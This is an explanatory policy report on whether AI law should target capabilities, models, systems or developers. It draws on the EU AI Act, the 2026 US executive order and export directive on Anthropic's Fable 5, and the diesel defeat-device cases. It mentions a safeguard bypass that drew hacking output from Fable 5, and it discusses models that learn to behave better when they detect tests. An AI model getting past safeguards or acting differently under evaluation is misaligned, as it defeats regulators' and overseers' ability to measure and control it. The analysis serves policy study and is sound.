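# Regulating specific dangerous capabilities of AI models versus regulating whole AI systems

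## What can an AI rule aim at?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) at several points. Some laws forbid one thing that AI software can do, such as making fake nude pictures of a real person. Others set conditions for releasing a large model of any kind, for selling an AI product for a sensitive purpose such as hiring, or for running a company that trains large models. The choice mattered little when most AI software did a single job, because a rule about a face-recognition program was also a rule about face recognition and about the program's maker. General-purpose models can perform many tasks, including some their developers did not foresee, so a rule about one ability is no longer also a rule about the whole model and its developer. Such a rule can leave the model's other abilities available, or it can take the whole model off the market.

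An AI rule can target a capability, a model, an AI system in a given use, or a developer. A capability is something a model can do when a competent person prompts and equips it, even if nobody ever uses it that way. The model is the trained network, before anyone builds it into a product. An AI system is a product or service that combines one or more models with an interface, tools and protective measures. The developer is the company that trains the model. EU law instead uses the terms "provider", for whoever places a model or system on the market, and "deployer", for a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority.

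### One image model under four kinds of rule

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose image model that can restore damaged photographs, swap a background or change the colour of a coat. The model can also turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude image of them. A second company builds the model into a retouching app for phones, and the app's customers upload pictures of anyone they like.

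In its strictest form, a rule aimed at the capability would forbid anyone to offer a model that can undress a person in a photograph. The developer would have to train the ability out or keep the model off the market. Releasing a model with the ability would break the rule, even before any customer used it, but everything else the model does would stay lawful. A milder form forbids supplying the ability without protection, so a developer can comply by putting a reliable filter around the model instead of changing the network itself. The EU's ban on "nudification", which began to apply in December 2026, is mostly of the milder kind. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adequate safeguards can keep a system lawful unless making such pictures is its intended purpose.

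If lawmakers aim at the model, they may leave undressing out of the statute entirely. The statute instead covers the image model because of some general feature, such as the amount of computation used to train it. The developer must then test the model for dangerous uses before release, document the results and perhaps obtain a licence. Undressing becomes one of the risks that the developer ought to look for and might miss. If the regulator refuses the licence, the developer can't release the model for photo restoration either.

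A rule aimed at the AI system in a given use applies to the retouching app. Its maker might have to screen uploads, refuse certain edits and keep logs, while an app sold for undressing people would be illegal. A tailor's virtual fitting room built on the same model could face lighter duties or none. A customer who uses the app on a classmate's photograph can break the law separately, as a user. The developer of the underlying model may have no duties if it sells no app.

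A rule aimed at the developer regulates how the company operates, requiring it to keep and follow a written safety policy, report serious incidents, admit auditors, and protect employees who raise concerns. These duties cover the image model, its successor, and models that the company only uses internally. But the company could meet all of them and still release a model that digitally undresses people in photos, as long as it had considered that risk under its policy and accepted it.

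### Capability, tendency and safeguard

Lawmakers and journalists often use "capability" to mean a model's tendencies or its safeguards, but what a regulator has to prove depends on which of the three a rule covers. An image model has the capability to produce naked pictures if it can produce them for someone who knows how to ask. Its tendency, or propensity, is what it does in ordinary use, such as showing the subject naked when a customer asks only for a portrait "at the beach". A safeguard is a measure that stops or limits harmful use of a capability the model may still have, such as a filter that inspects each picture before the customer sees it.

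These vary independently. One model may be able to undress people in images but almost never do so unprompted, while another may do it often but sit behind a filter that catches nearly every case. To establish a capability, a tester looks for the best result that skill and patience can extract, whereas to establish a tendency, a tester counts what happens over many everyday requests. The EU's voluntary compliance guide for developers of large models, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, has a safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). According to the law firm BCLP, in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, that chapter's appendix treats capabilities and propensities (tendencies) as separate sources of risk. It lists offensive hacking ability and the ability to evade human oversight as capabilities, and misalignment with human intent, unreliable performance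 and lawlessness as propensities.

Developers commonly train models to refuse harmful requests. This training is hard to categorize because it changes a model's tendency to comply but may leave the capability intact. This report treats it as a safeguard, since it limits use without guaranteeing that the capability is gone.

Two products from the American AI company Anthropic show why this distinction matters. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. In the terms used here, they are two AI systems that share one model and one set of capabilities, although almost everyone, including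 the US government, calls them two models.

### Trigger and duty

Each of the four rules about the image model has to specify whom it covers and what it requires of them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, treats this as the basic design problem of regulation and describes a threshold as the usual solution. The lawmaker chooses a quantity *x* and a value *t*, and anyone for whom *x* exceeds *t* comes under closer scrutiny. Under US banking law, for example, a bank with $250 billion or more in assets counts as systemically important and gets heightened supervision from the Federal Reserve.

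Banking rules use a $250 billion asset threshold to identify banks whose failure would hurt everyone else, not because holding that much is wrong. AI law has a similar separation between a rule's trigger and its duty. The trigger is the fact that brings someone under the rule. The duty is what that person must then do, and what they must do it to. The two can have different targets. For example, a legislature could require any company whose model can generate fake nude images of real people to publish a yearly safety report covering its whole business. The trigger would be a capability of the model, but the duty would fall on the developer.

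A rule triggered by a specific capability can still impose a broad duty, including withdrawal of the entire model. Much of the argument over "capability-based" regulation goes wrong because people assume that such a rule must be narrow.

### The layers of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the largest single collection of such rules, and different parts of it target different things. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

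The top tier prohibits nine practices. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, including those on social scoring, untargeted scraping of the internet to build face-recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Most of the bans apply to the use of an AI system in a particular setting, rather than to a capability. For example, emotion recognition is banned at work and in education, but the Commission's overview also lists it among the high-risk uses that remain lawful under conditions, even though the software's ability is the same. The ninth ban is the exception because it covers an output and applies wherever a system produces it.

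The next layer covers high-risk systems, whose use has serious consequences for people, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets a loan or controlling safety parts in critical infrastructure. The duties apply to the system and include standards for training data, technical documentation and quality management. The Digital Omnibus has postponed these duties, and the first now apply from December 2027. Responsibility also depends on use. Under an amended article, a firm that turns another firm's AI system into a high-risk one takes over as provider. The original provider must hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

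The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model qualifies once its training has used more than a set amount of computation. Although capabilities determine which models qualify, the duties cover the model as a whole, and the rules don't prohibit any particular ability. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes the duties as identifying, assessing, mitigating and reporting safety and security risks throughout the model's lifecycle.

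The leading American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, move further from the model by putting most of their duties on the company. The table compares these rules with two federal measures from June 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | Duty, and who bears it | Target of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, first eight prohibited practices | A named practice, often in a named setting | Providers and deployers must not engage in it | Mostly the AI system in a given use |
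| EU AI Act, ban on nudification and child abuse material | Ability to generate the material, together with purpose or missing safeguards | Providers must not market such a system; deployers must not use one for that purpose | Capability, as found in an AI system |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (duties postponed) | Use in a listed field | Providers and deployers must meet standards for data, documentation and oversight | AI system in a given use |
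| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Advanced capabilities, presumed from training computation | Providers must assess, reduce and report risks | Model |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Training computation and company revenue | Developers must publish safety policies and report incidents | Developer |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Hacking capability, measured by a classified benchmark | Developers may give the government early access | Model |
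| US Commerce Department letter of 12 June 2026 (controls lifted 30 June) | Two named products of one company | Anthropic must obtain a licence before any foreign access | Model, and all access to it |

Only one row has a capability as the main element of both the trigger and the duty. In the other rows, capabilities either help decide who the rule covers or play no explicit part. The White House Accord, a set of voluntary company commitments that followed in September 2026, would go in the developer column. The two federal measures from June need a fuller account because their remedies matched the concerns behind them least closely.

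### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic had announced that an earlier Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a fairly pure capability trigger. It directs agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, makes that determination, which does not depend on the model's size, training cost or developer.

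Crossing the threshold has consequences for the whole model. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and to work with officials on choosing those partners. The order expressly rules out reading it as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A separate section directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That section enforces existing criminal law against the user and doesn't regulate models.

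The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined, and that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers stay away or the criteria are too narrow. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more favorable, arguing that a later mandatory regime would need a government benchmark for identifying when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Both assessments can be right, because a good trigger is useful even when the duty attached to it is weak, as a legislature can strengthen the duty later.

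### The export controls of 12 June

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department acted under different powers. On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In the letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Lutnick told the company to apply for an individual licence before it exported or transferred either product to another country, or gave any foreigner access to it. This covered foreign citizens inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both products off for everybody.

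Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), whose reporter saw a copy. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Neither ground names a capability. The same evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter contained no specific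 details of the security concern.

Events in the days before the directive indicate which capability was at issue. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June, and that worries about unauthorised Chinese access also played a part. Anthropic's account of 30 June confirms that the directive came after the government learned of the Amazon report. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, was more guarded. He told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation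 of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026).

The evidence points to three linked worries: the underlying model was very good at hacking, its safeguard had been shown not to block that ability completely, and hostile intelligence services might benefit. Statements from both sides support the first two well, but the sides flatly disagree about how serious the gap in the safeguard was.

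David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the problem or withdraw the product. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, presents that account alongside Anthropic's, in which a tester had found a handful of minor flaws. Anthropic later reported that it had given the single exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but government testers could check it, and it seriously weakens the claim that the Amazon report had exposed a unique capability. Four members of Congress from both parties raised the same issue in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*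 (2026), which asked whether the capability of concern was unique to any developer and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard.

The government has a better argument than the one Sacks made. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same network with filters added. An official could reasonably treat a small bypass as evidence about how strong the filters are, and worry more about the abilities they hold back than about what the bypass had exposed so far. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, that no tester had found a "universal" one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, and that recalling products over narrow bypasses would halt new releases across the industry, since every known safeguard has them. The company is probably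 right about the effect on new releases. Nobody outside the company could know on 12 June whether a universal bypass was close.

So the worry was about one capability and one safeguard, but the directive covered all foreign access to everything the model could do. Part of the reason is that export law fits AI badly. Rozenshtein separates three things such a control might reach. The first is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained network. The statute fits weights best, but customers never receive them, so a control on weights would have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign staff. The second is dangerous output, such as information that helps someone carry out a cyberattack. Controlling that would amount to regulating a capability. The third is any use of the running model, which is how Anthropic read the letter. That reading has the weakest legal basis. Mayer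 Brown notes that three advisory opinions from the department, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote access to software as outside export control, and that a bill pending in Congress would grant the power the letter relied on. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada went to court to have the directive set aside.

The breadth of the restriction also hurt defenders. Some of the people who lost access had been using the models to find and repair flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

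Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and answers, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but interrupted more harmless coding work. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), citing Lutnick's second letter, reports that on 26 June he lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations after determining that appropriate safeguards were in place. The department removed the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. The controls had taken a whole model off the market, and the department lifted them after Anthropic changed a filter. Anthropic describes no change to what the underlying model can do.

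Its effect on other companies lasted longer. On 26 June OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it broadly only after officials approved in July. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes from this that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank is a political opponent of the administration, but Kessler came close to conceding the point in his testimony.

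The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August and declined to publish it, so if it is a licensing system, its trigger is secret. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models covered by the framework among the things the public did not know. In June, Mayer Brown had suggested the more ordinary approach of working out which technical parameters cause concern and publishing them as an entry on the export control list. Every developer could then see in advance what level of each capability would bring its model under control.

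## What does regulatory theory say about design standards, performance standards and bans?

Once lawmakers have chosen a trigger, they must decide whether to require developers to take a particular protective measure, achieve a measured result, produce a safety plan or pay for any harm. Regulators of cars, pipelines and factories have faced the same choice for decades. Cary Coglianese, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, developed a widely used classification of the options. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 report on high-hazard industries, builds on it.

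The scheme sorts rules by whether they require means or ends. A means-based rule requires an action, such as fitting a particular valve. An ends-based rule requires a result, such as keeping a factory's emissions below a set level, and lets the firm decide how to achieve it. Rules also differ in scale. A micro rule deals with one contributor to the regulator's ultimate concern, while a macro rule directs the firm to address the whole problem. The US road-safety agency writes both micro and macro rules. It addresses crashes through hundreds of separate standards for features such as brakes, lights and stability. For fuel economy, it sets one average figure for a manufacturer's whole fleet, and the manufacturer chooses the engines, weights and body shapes.

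### Four kinds of rule

Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of rule. The last column of the table applies each to the hypothetical image model that can undress people in photographs.

| Kind | Common names | Ordinary example | Example for the image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-means | Design standard, prescriptive rule | Build the pipeline from a specified grade of steel | Put a specified type of nudity filter between the model and the customer |
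| Micro-ends | Performance standard | Show that everyone can leave the building within a set time | Refuse at least 999 of every 1,000 undressing requests in a regulator's test |
| Macro-means | Management-based rule | Analyse the plant's hazards, write a safety plan and revise it regularly | Study how people might misuse the model, write a plan and follow it |
| Macro-ends | General duty, liability | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards | Compensate anyone whom the model's pictures harm |

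Liability changes behaviour in much the same way as regulation, even though nobody tells the firm beforehand what to do. Cleaners put out wet-floor signs because their employers fear a lawsuit, and a rule requiring the signs would have the same effect.

The common names for these types of rule cause confusion. Some professionals say "performance-based" when they mean management-based rules, although management-based rules prescribe actions, such as writing a plan, that even a firm with a spotless safety record must take. Many rules also mix types, for example by requiring protective equipment (a means) that has passed a fire test (an end). The National Academies classify a duty to disclose information as micro-means if it exists to inform customers, and as macro-means if it exists to make the firm face its own contribution to the problem. California's requirement that AI developers publish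 safety policies plausibly serves both purposes.

### When each kind works

A prescriptive rule is easy to follow and check, because an inspector only has to look for the required valve. But the regulator must already know a method that works and suits most firms. Prescriptive rules work best when firms are similar and technology changes slowly. If a better valve comes along, firms have to wait for a waiver or a new rule before they can switch to it. A law that specified one kind of nudity filter could be out of date within months.

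Performance standards require less engineering knowledge from the regulator. Firms know their own products better than officials do, and each can find its cheapest way to comply, which matters most when firms differ. Presidents Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama, or their officials, all told agencies to favour performance standards. Coglianese objects in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, published in The Regulatory Review, that this bipartisan enthusiasm overlooks a crucial assumption, that the regulator can tell what result the firm has achieved.

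The choice of standard depends heavily on what regulators can measure, as water pollution shows. Emissions from a single outlet are easy to measure and track the damage closely. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service notes that runoff from fields is difficult or impossible to observe, which makes the choice of standard much less clear. AI has similar cases. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can inspect the inputs and outputs, but when a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, nobody can monitor most of the use.

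A management-based rule suits problems whose causes are complicated and differ from site to site, or whose worst outcomes are too rare to measure. Coglianese has come to favour this kind of rule for AI. The regulator needs staff who can tell a serious safety plan from one that is only well presented, and small firms may lack the people to write a serious plan. Liability requires the least advance knowledge, but it takes effect only after the harm. Firms may also underestimate their risk, or count on bankruptcy to limit what they owe.

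Hueth and Melkonyan (2003), in *Performance, Process, and Design Standards in Environmental Regulation*, put several of these conditions into one economic model. A firm can choose among several technologies for controlling pollution. It knows how well each one works, and one of them brings it a private benefit. The regulator cannot rank the technologies but knows of one that beats a random pick. The firm also decides how much care to take in running whatever it installs, and the regulator can observe that care only by paying for inspections. A bad pollution outcome costs the firm *d* and costs society *D*. The firm's total wealth is *W*, and the model assumes that

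*D* > *W* > *d*.

Suppose the regulator mandates the technology it knows, which is a design standard. The firm installs it, but takes only as much care as its own loss *d* justifies. Under a performance standard, the regulator instead pays to measure pollution and charges a penalty *w* when pollution is high. The firm then has a reason to use what it knows about the technologies and to run them carefully. But the regulator cannot take more than the firm has, so

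*w* + *d* ≤ *W*.

A firm with $1 billion that could do $50 billion of damage can lose at most a fiftieth of that amount, so it will act as if no more than that were at stake. In the model, performance standards work better when pollution is cheap to measure and a penalty the firm can afford is large enough to change its choices. Design standards work better when measurement is expensive and the regulator knows nearly as much about the technology as the firm does. If inspection is cheap, the regulator can add it to a design standard to enforce proper care as well.

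In the theoretical model, the choice of instrument for AI depends on the harm. A performance standard looks promising for fake nudes, because the output is visible and a large developer could pay for the damage its pictures do. Damage from an AI model that can hack could exceed what even a very rich company can pay, and the AI model's abilities are much harder to measure than the content of a picture. Those two facts would normally favour a design standard, but AI regulators usually know far less than developers about which protective methods work, which weakens the case for one. So no single instrument does well for hacking, and the case for combining them is stronger.

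The usual economic argument for performance standards also assumes competitive markets. A performance standard is generally not the best rule when a firm has market power and making the product safer changes the cost of producing each extra unit. For example, a manufacturer with market power probably sells too little already, and it can comply with a cap on total emissions by selling even less. A few large companies train the most advanced AI models, so this qualification probably matters for regulating them.

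None of this theory rests on much data. Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, told a meeting of pipeline-safety advisers that there was little systematic evidence on the advantages of the different designs, and that people relied too much on generic lists of pros and cons. The National Academies committee studied pipelines in the US and Canada and offshore drilling in the US and the North Sea, and found that every regime used all four kinds of rule. It also noted that a performance standard gives firms no extra freedom if they currently have only one way to meet it. If filters were the only reliable way to stop an image model from undressing people, a rule requiring that result would in practice require a filter.

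### Where a ban fits

The scheme has no separate category for feature-specific bans, because a ban can concern either a means or an end. The rule "No app may include an undressing mode" prohibits a component, so it works as a design standard that forbids a feature rather than requiring one. The rule "No app may produce a nude picture of a real person without their consent" prohibits a result, so it is a performance standard with the permitted level set at zero.

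A ban on a component is simple to enforce because an official can open the app and look for the mode. But the app's maker can comply by deleting the button, even if the underlying model still produces the same picture when a customer types the request. The ban would catch honest firms and products that advertise the feature, but miss many others that offer the same capability.

By contrast, a ban on a result covers every way of producing the picture, including ways nobody had thought of when the law passed. But no filter stops everything, so filters can't meet a requirement of zero failures. If the law instead accepts adequate safeguards, as the EU's ban does, somebody has to decide how to test them, and a firm can design its safeguards to pass the test rather than to prevent the harm.

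Whether such a ban is micro or macro depends on how lawmakers describe the problem. If the problem is fake nudes, a ban on producing them is macro because it addresses the whole problem. The same ban is micro if the problem is the harm that image models do in general, since it covers only one source of that harm. A developer could obey it while its model was used to forge identity documents.

### The truck engines

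Diesel emissions are the best-studied example of firms designing products to pass a test. US law limits how much nitrogen oxide (NOx), a pollutant that helps form smog, an engine may emit. In the 1990s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checked truck engines with a 20-minute laboratory test, running each engine through more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaging the results. Truckinginfo described the test as simulating stop-and-go city driving. Long-distance trucks, however, spend much of their time at a steady speed on highways.

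By then, engines had on-board computers. According to the government, seven manufacturers programmed these computers to make the engines run cleanly under test conditions. After a while on the open road, the computers changed the fuel settings to improve mileage and responsiveness, and NOx emissions rose to as much as three times the limit.

The seven companies had 95 per cent of the American market for heavy diesel engines. According to the Justice Department's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement With Diesel Engine Industry* (1998), 1.3 million engines were affected, and they emitted more than 1.3 million tons of excess NOx in 1998 alone. That was 6 per cent of all NOx from American cars, trucks and industry, or as much as 65 million cars would emit. Coglianese and Nash report in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the pollution may have contributed to more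 than 4,100 premature deaths.

Some of the engines had been on sale since 1988. The EPA discovered the problem in 1997, when it tested one of them. The companies settled in October 1998 for more than $1 billion, of which $83.4 million was a civil penalty, a record for an environmental case. The EPA expected the companies to spend more than $850 million on cleaner new engines, rebuilding old ones, recalls and new testing, and another $109.5 million on projects to reduce NOx. The companies also had to pass further tests in addition to the old 20-minute procedure.

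The manufacturers disputed the charge. Transport Topics' *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test* reported that they felt betrayed by the agency. The Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the engines had met the EPA's standard on the EPA's own test, using electronic controls the EPA had approved. The government alleged that Mack and Renault had not adequately disclosed their software strategies, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1998). Because the companies settled, no court decided who was right. The manufacturers had a fair complaint about the test, which left out much of what trucks do. But the law required more than passing the test, because the Clean Air Act separately prohibits "defeat devices", which are designed to bypass or disable an engine's emission controls.

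### Volkswagen

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for stricter American emissions limits. According to court documents summarised in the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they concluded that they could not meet the NOx standard with a car that enough Americans would buy, so they wrote software to recognise the emissions test.

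The EPA tested cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still, and ran them through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software checked for that sequence. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's notice to the company, which listed steering-wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure among the software's inputs. When these matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise it cut them back, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx.

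The deception became more sophisticated over time. Around 2012 some cars developed hardware faults, and engineers suspected that the clean "dyno mode" was putting too much stress on the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that cars started in "street mode" and switched to dyno mode only when they detected a test. They also added a function that read the steering wheel angle to make detection more reliable. Volkswagen installed the update in cars already on the road and told regulators and customers that it would fix durability and emissions problems.

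Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring diesel cars on the road with portable equipment, in a study paid for by a small non-profit group, the International Council on Clean Transportation. They published their results in March 2014. Regulators in California and at the EPA then asked Volkswagen for an explanation, and for more than 18 months its employees blamed innocent technical faults in the data and presentations they supplied. The EPA formally accused the company in September 2015. By then the cheating had lasted nearly seven model years. It affected about 590,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen put the worldwide total at 11 million.

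In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion the year before, for a total of about $20 billion in the US alone. Repairs took even longer than the investigation. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* lists approvals of modifications for different models between January 2017 and July 2018.

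The EPA could have caught Volkswagen much earlier, because the company's software would have failed tests that the agency already used for heavy-duty engines, according to CCJ's *EPA could have caught Volkswagen early on*. The agency had applied the lesson of the 1990s only to trucks, where it concentrated its road testing, reasoning that they produced most of the emissions.

### Teaching to the test

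Performance standards give firms the flexibility to innovate. Drawing on the two cases, Coglianese and Nash's *The Law of the Test* (2017) argues that this flexibility also "facilitates, if not invites" products that pass the test while frustrating the regulator's broader aims. In practice, a performance standard requires firms to pass a particular test, so it controls pollution only as far as the test resembles real driving. Regulators therefore have to anticipate how firms might respond to a test and keep looking for signs of evasion after the product is on sale.

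Coglianese calls the milder form of this "teaching to the test", by analogy with schools that drill pupils in exam technique. It need not involve deceit, and in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, he distinguishes it from both fraud and tunnel vision, where the regulator measures one goal and firms sacrifice another. Child-resistant medicine bottles are an example of tunnel vision. The first standard tested only whether children could open them. Many adults couldn't either, and some left their aspirin bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Early American air bags passed tests that used dummies the size of an average man, and then killed children and smaller adults in minor crashes.

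Coglianese and Nash write that Volkswagen followed the truck-engine makers' playbook. The outcome was the same, but the methods differed in a way that matters for test design. The truck engines polluted under conditions that the test left out, which a regulator can address by testing more conditions. Volkswagen's software detected the test itself, and it could have been programmed to detect any additional published drive cycles too. To catch it, a tester had to make the test unpredictable or measure the car in conditions that the software would not identify as a test.

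### A ban on one feature, in court

The law against defeat devices is itself a feature-specific ban, because it forbids only one function of an engine's software. In July 2026 an English court had to decide whether the British version bans a component or a result. About 1.6 million people had brought claims against Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan, Peugeot-Citroën and other manufacturers. Both sides agreed that the cars did not have to meet the laboratory emissions limits on the road, so the claims depended on the ban.

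The claimants wanted a test based on results, under which software that made emissions controls less effective on the road could count as a defeat device. The judge read the ban more narrowly. According to the press summary of the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a device is prohibited only if it senses something about the emissions test and is meant to make the controls work better when it does. Leigh Day (2026), a firm acting for the claimants, counts three vehicles with prohibited devices among the 20 samples she examined. Its lawyers also say the ruling puts Britain at odds with much of Europe. The court scheduled a further trial on remedies for October 2026.

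The judge also considered a broader definition, in case hers was wrong. Under it, she would have found more defeat devices, including some in each lead manufacturer's cars, but most of the claims would still have failed. Some of the software operated only outside normal driving conditions. In other cases the claimants had not proved any loss of effectiveness, because road tests were hard to interpret and no method of isolating one setting's effect on NOx was entirely satisfactory. The narrow ban therefore did not cover some software that made cars dirtier, while a broader ban would have depended on effects that were hard to measure. Volkswagen's software was clearly a defeat device under either definition. In an earlier judgment, quoted by Auto Express, another High Court judge called it a "fundamental subversion of the test".

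### What carries over to AI

AI developers have an incentive similar to that of the engine makers. Engines had less power and burned more fuel when they ran cleanly, and a cautious model, like Fable 5 with its new filter, interrupts some harmless work. A developer therefore gains from a product that is restrictive in tests and more permissive for paying customers. It can end up with such a product without intending fraud if its engineers adjust a model until it passes a known set of questions and fix little else.

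Secrecy helps here much as road testing did for cars. The classified hacking benchmark in the June 2026 executive order is harder to train for than a published one, but secrecy also makes it harder for developers to tell whether their models reach the threshold. The government could publish the threshold and the type of task while keeping the questions secret.

AI companies, like Volkswagen, can also change their products after the test. A model approved in March may have different filters by April. The same flexibility can make problems faster to fix. Anthropic had a new filter running within three weeks of the export directive, while some Volkswagen owners waited almost three years for an approved repair. But nobody can add a filter to every copy of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

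Outsiders can test an AI product if they can use it. Amazon's researchers played a similar role to the West Virginia team when they found the gap in Fable 5's safeguards. But the university could measure an ordinary car on an ordinary road, whereas independent testers can't test a model that a company uses only internally or releases to a few approved partners unless the company or the government gives them access.

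The comparison fails because the tests measure different kinds of things. NOx is a physical quantity, so a tester can compare the same car's emissions in the laboratory and on the road using the same units. An instrument on the exhaust pipe captures whatever the car emits, so a low reading is good evidence about the engine under those conditions. Hacking ability has no agreed unit, and a model may fail a hacking task because it lacks the ability or because the tester prompted it badly or gave it poor tools. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a low exhaust reading, and it is usually the result sought in a dangerous-capability test.

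The two cases also differ in intent. Volkswagen's engineers wrote a function to detect the test, discussed it in meetings and left documents that prosecutors could use. A trained network could learn to behave better on inputs that look like tests even if nobody wrote such a function or wanted that behavior. The High Court's definition requires an intention to make the controls work differently during a test, so the learned behavior would probably not count as a defeat device. An AI law that copied this definition would ban deliberate cheating but allow the same behavior when nobody intended it.

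## How can a law define a dangerous capability?

Lawmakers can define a dangerous AI capability by its intended purpose, by what a product is able to do, by a list of named functions, by a test score, by how much the model helps a person with a stated level of skill, or by a stand-in such as the amount of computation used in training. The English High Court relied partly on purpose when it decided what counts as a defeat device, looking at what the manufacturer intended the software to do. Each method covers some harmless products and leaves out some dangerous ones, so real rules often combine several.

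### Purpose

In 2007 Germany made it a crime to prepare a computer offence by making, obtaining or distributing programs "whose purpose is the commission of such an offence". This alarmed security professionals, who break into their clients' networks with the same programs that criminals use. Some of them complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which rejected the complaints as inadmissible in 2009 because the law does not cover a program that is merely suitable for crime. Somebody must have written or modified the program with criminal use in mind, and that intention must show outwardly.

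This protects the professionals, but it also excludes any general-purpose model, however good at hacking, because its developer built it to do many things. Yet the section would cover a crude password-guesser that its author sells to criminals, even if free tools do the job better. A purpose test therefore works well for identifying blameworthy sellers, but not powerful products. The EU's nudification ban addresses this by adding a second test based on safeguards.

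### Ability, and Uber's argument

California took the other approach with self-driving cars. Its Vehicle Code defines autonomous technology as technology that has the "capability to drive a vehicle without the active physical control or monitoring" of a human operator. Companies need a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test cars with this technology.

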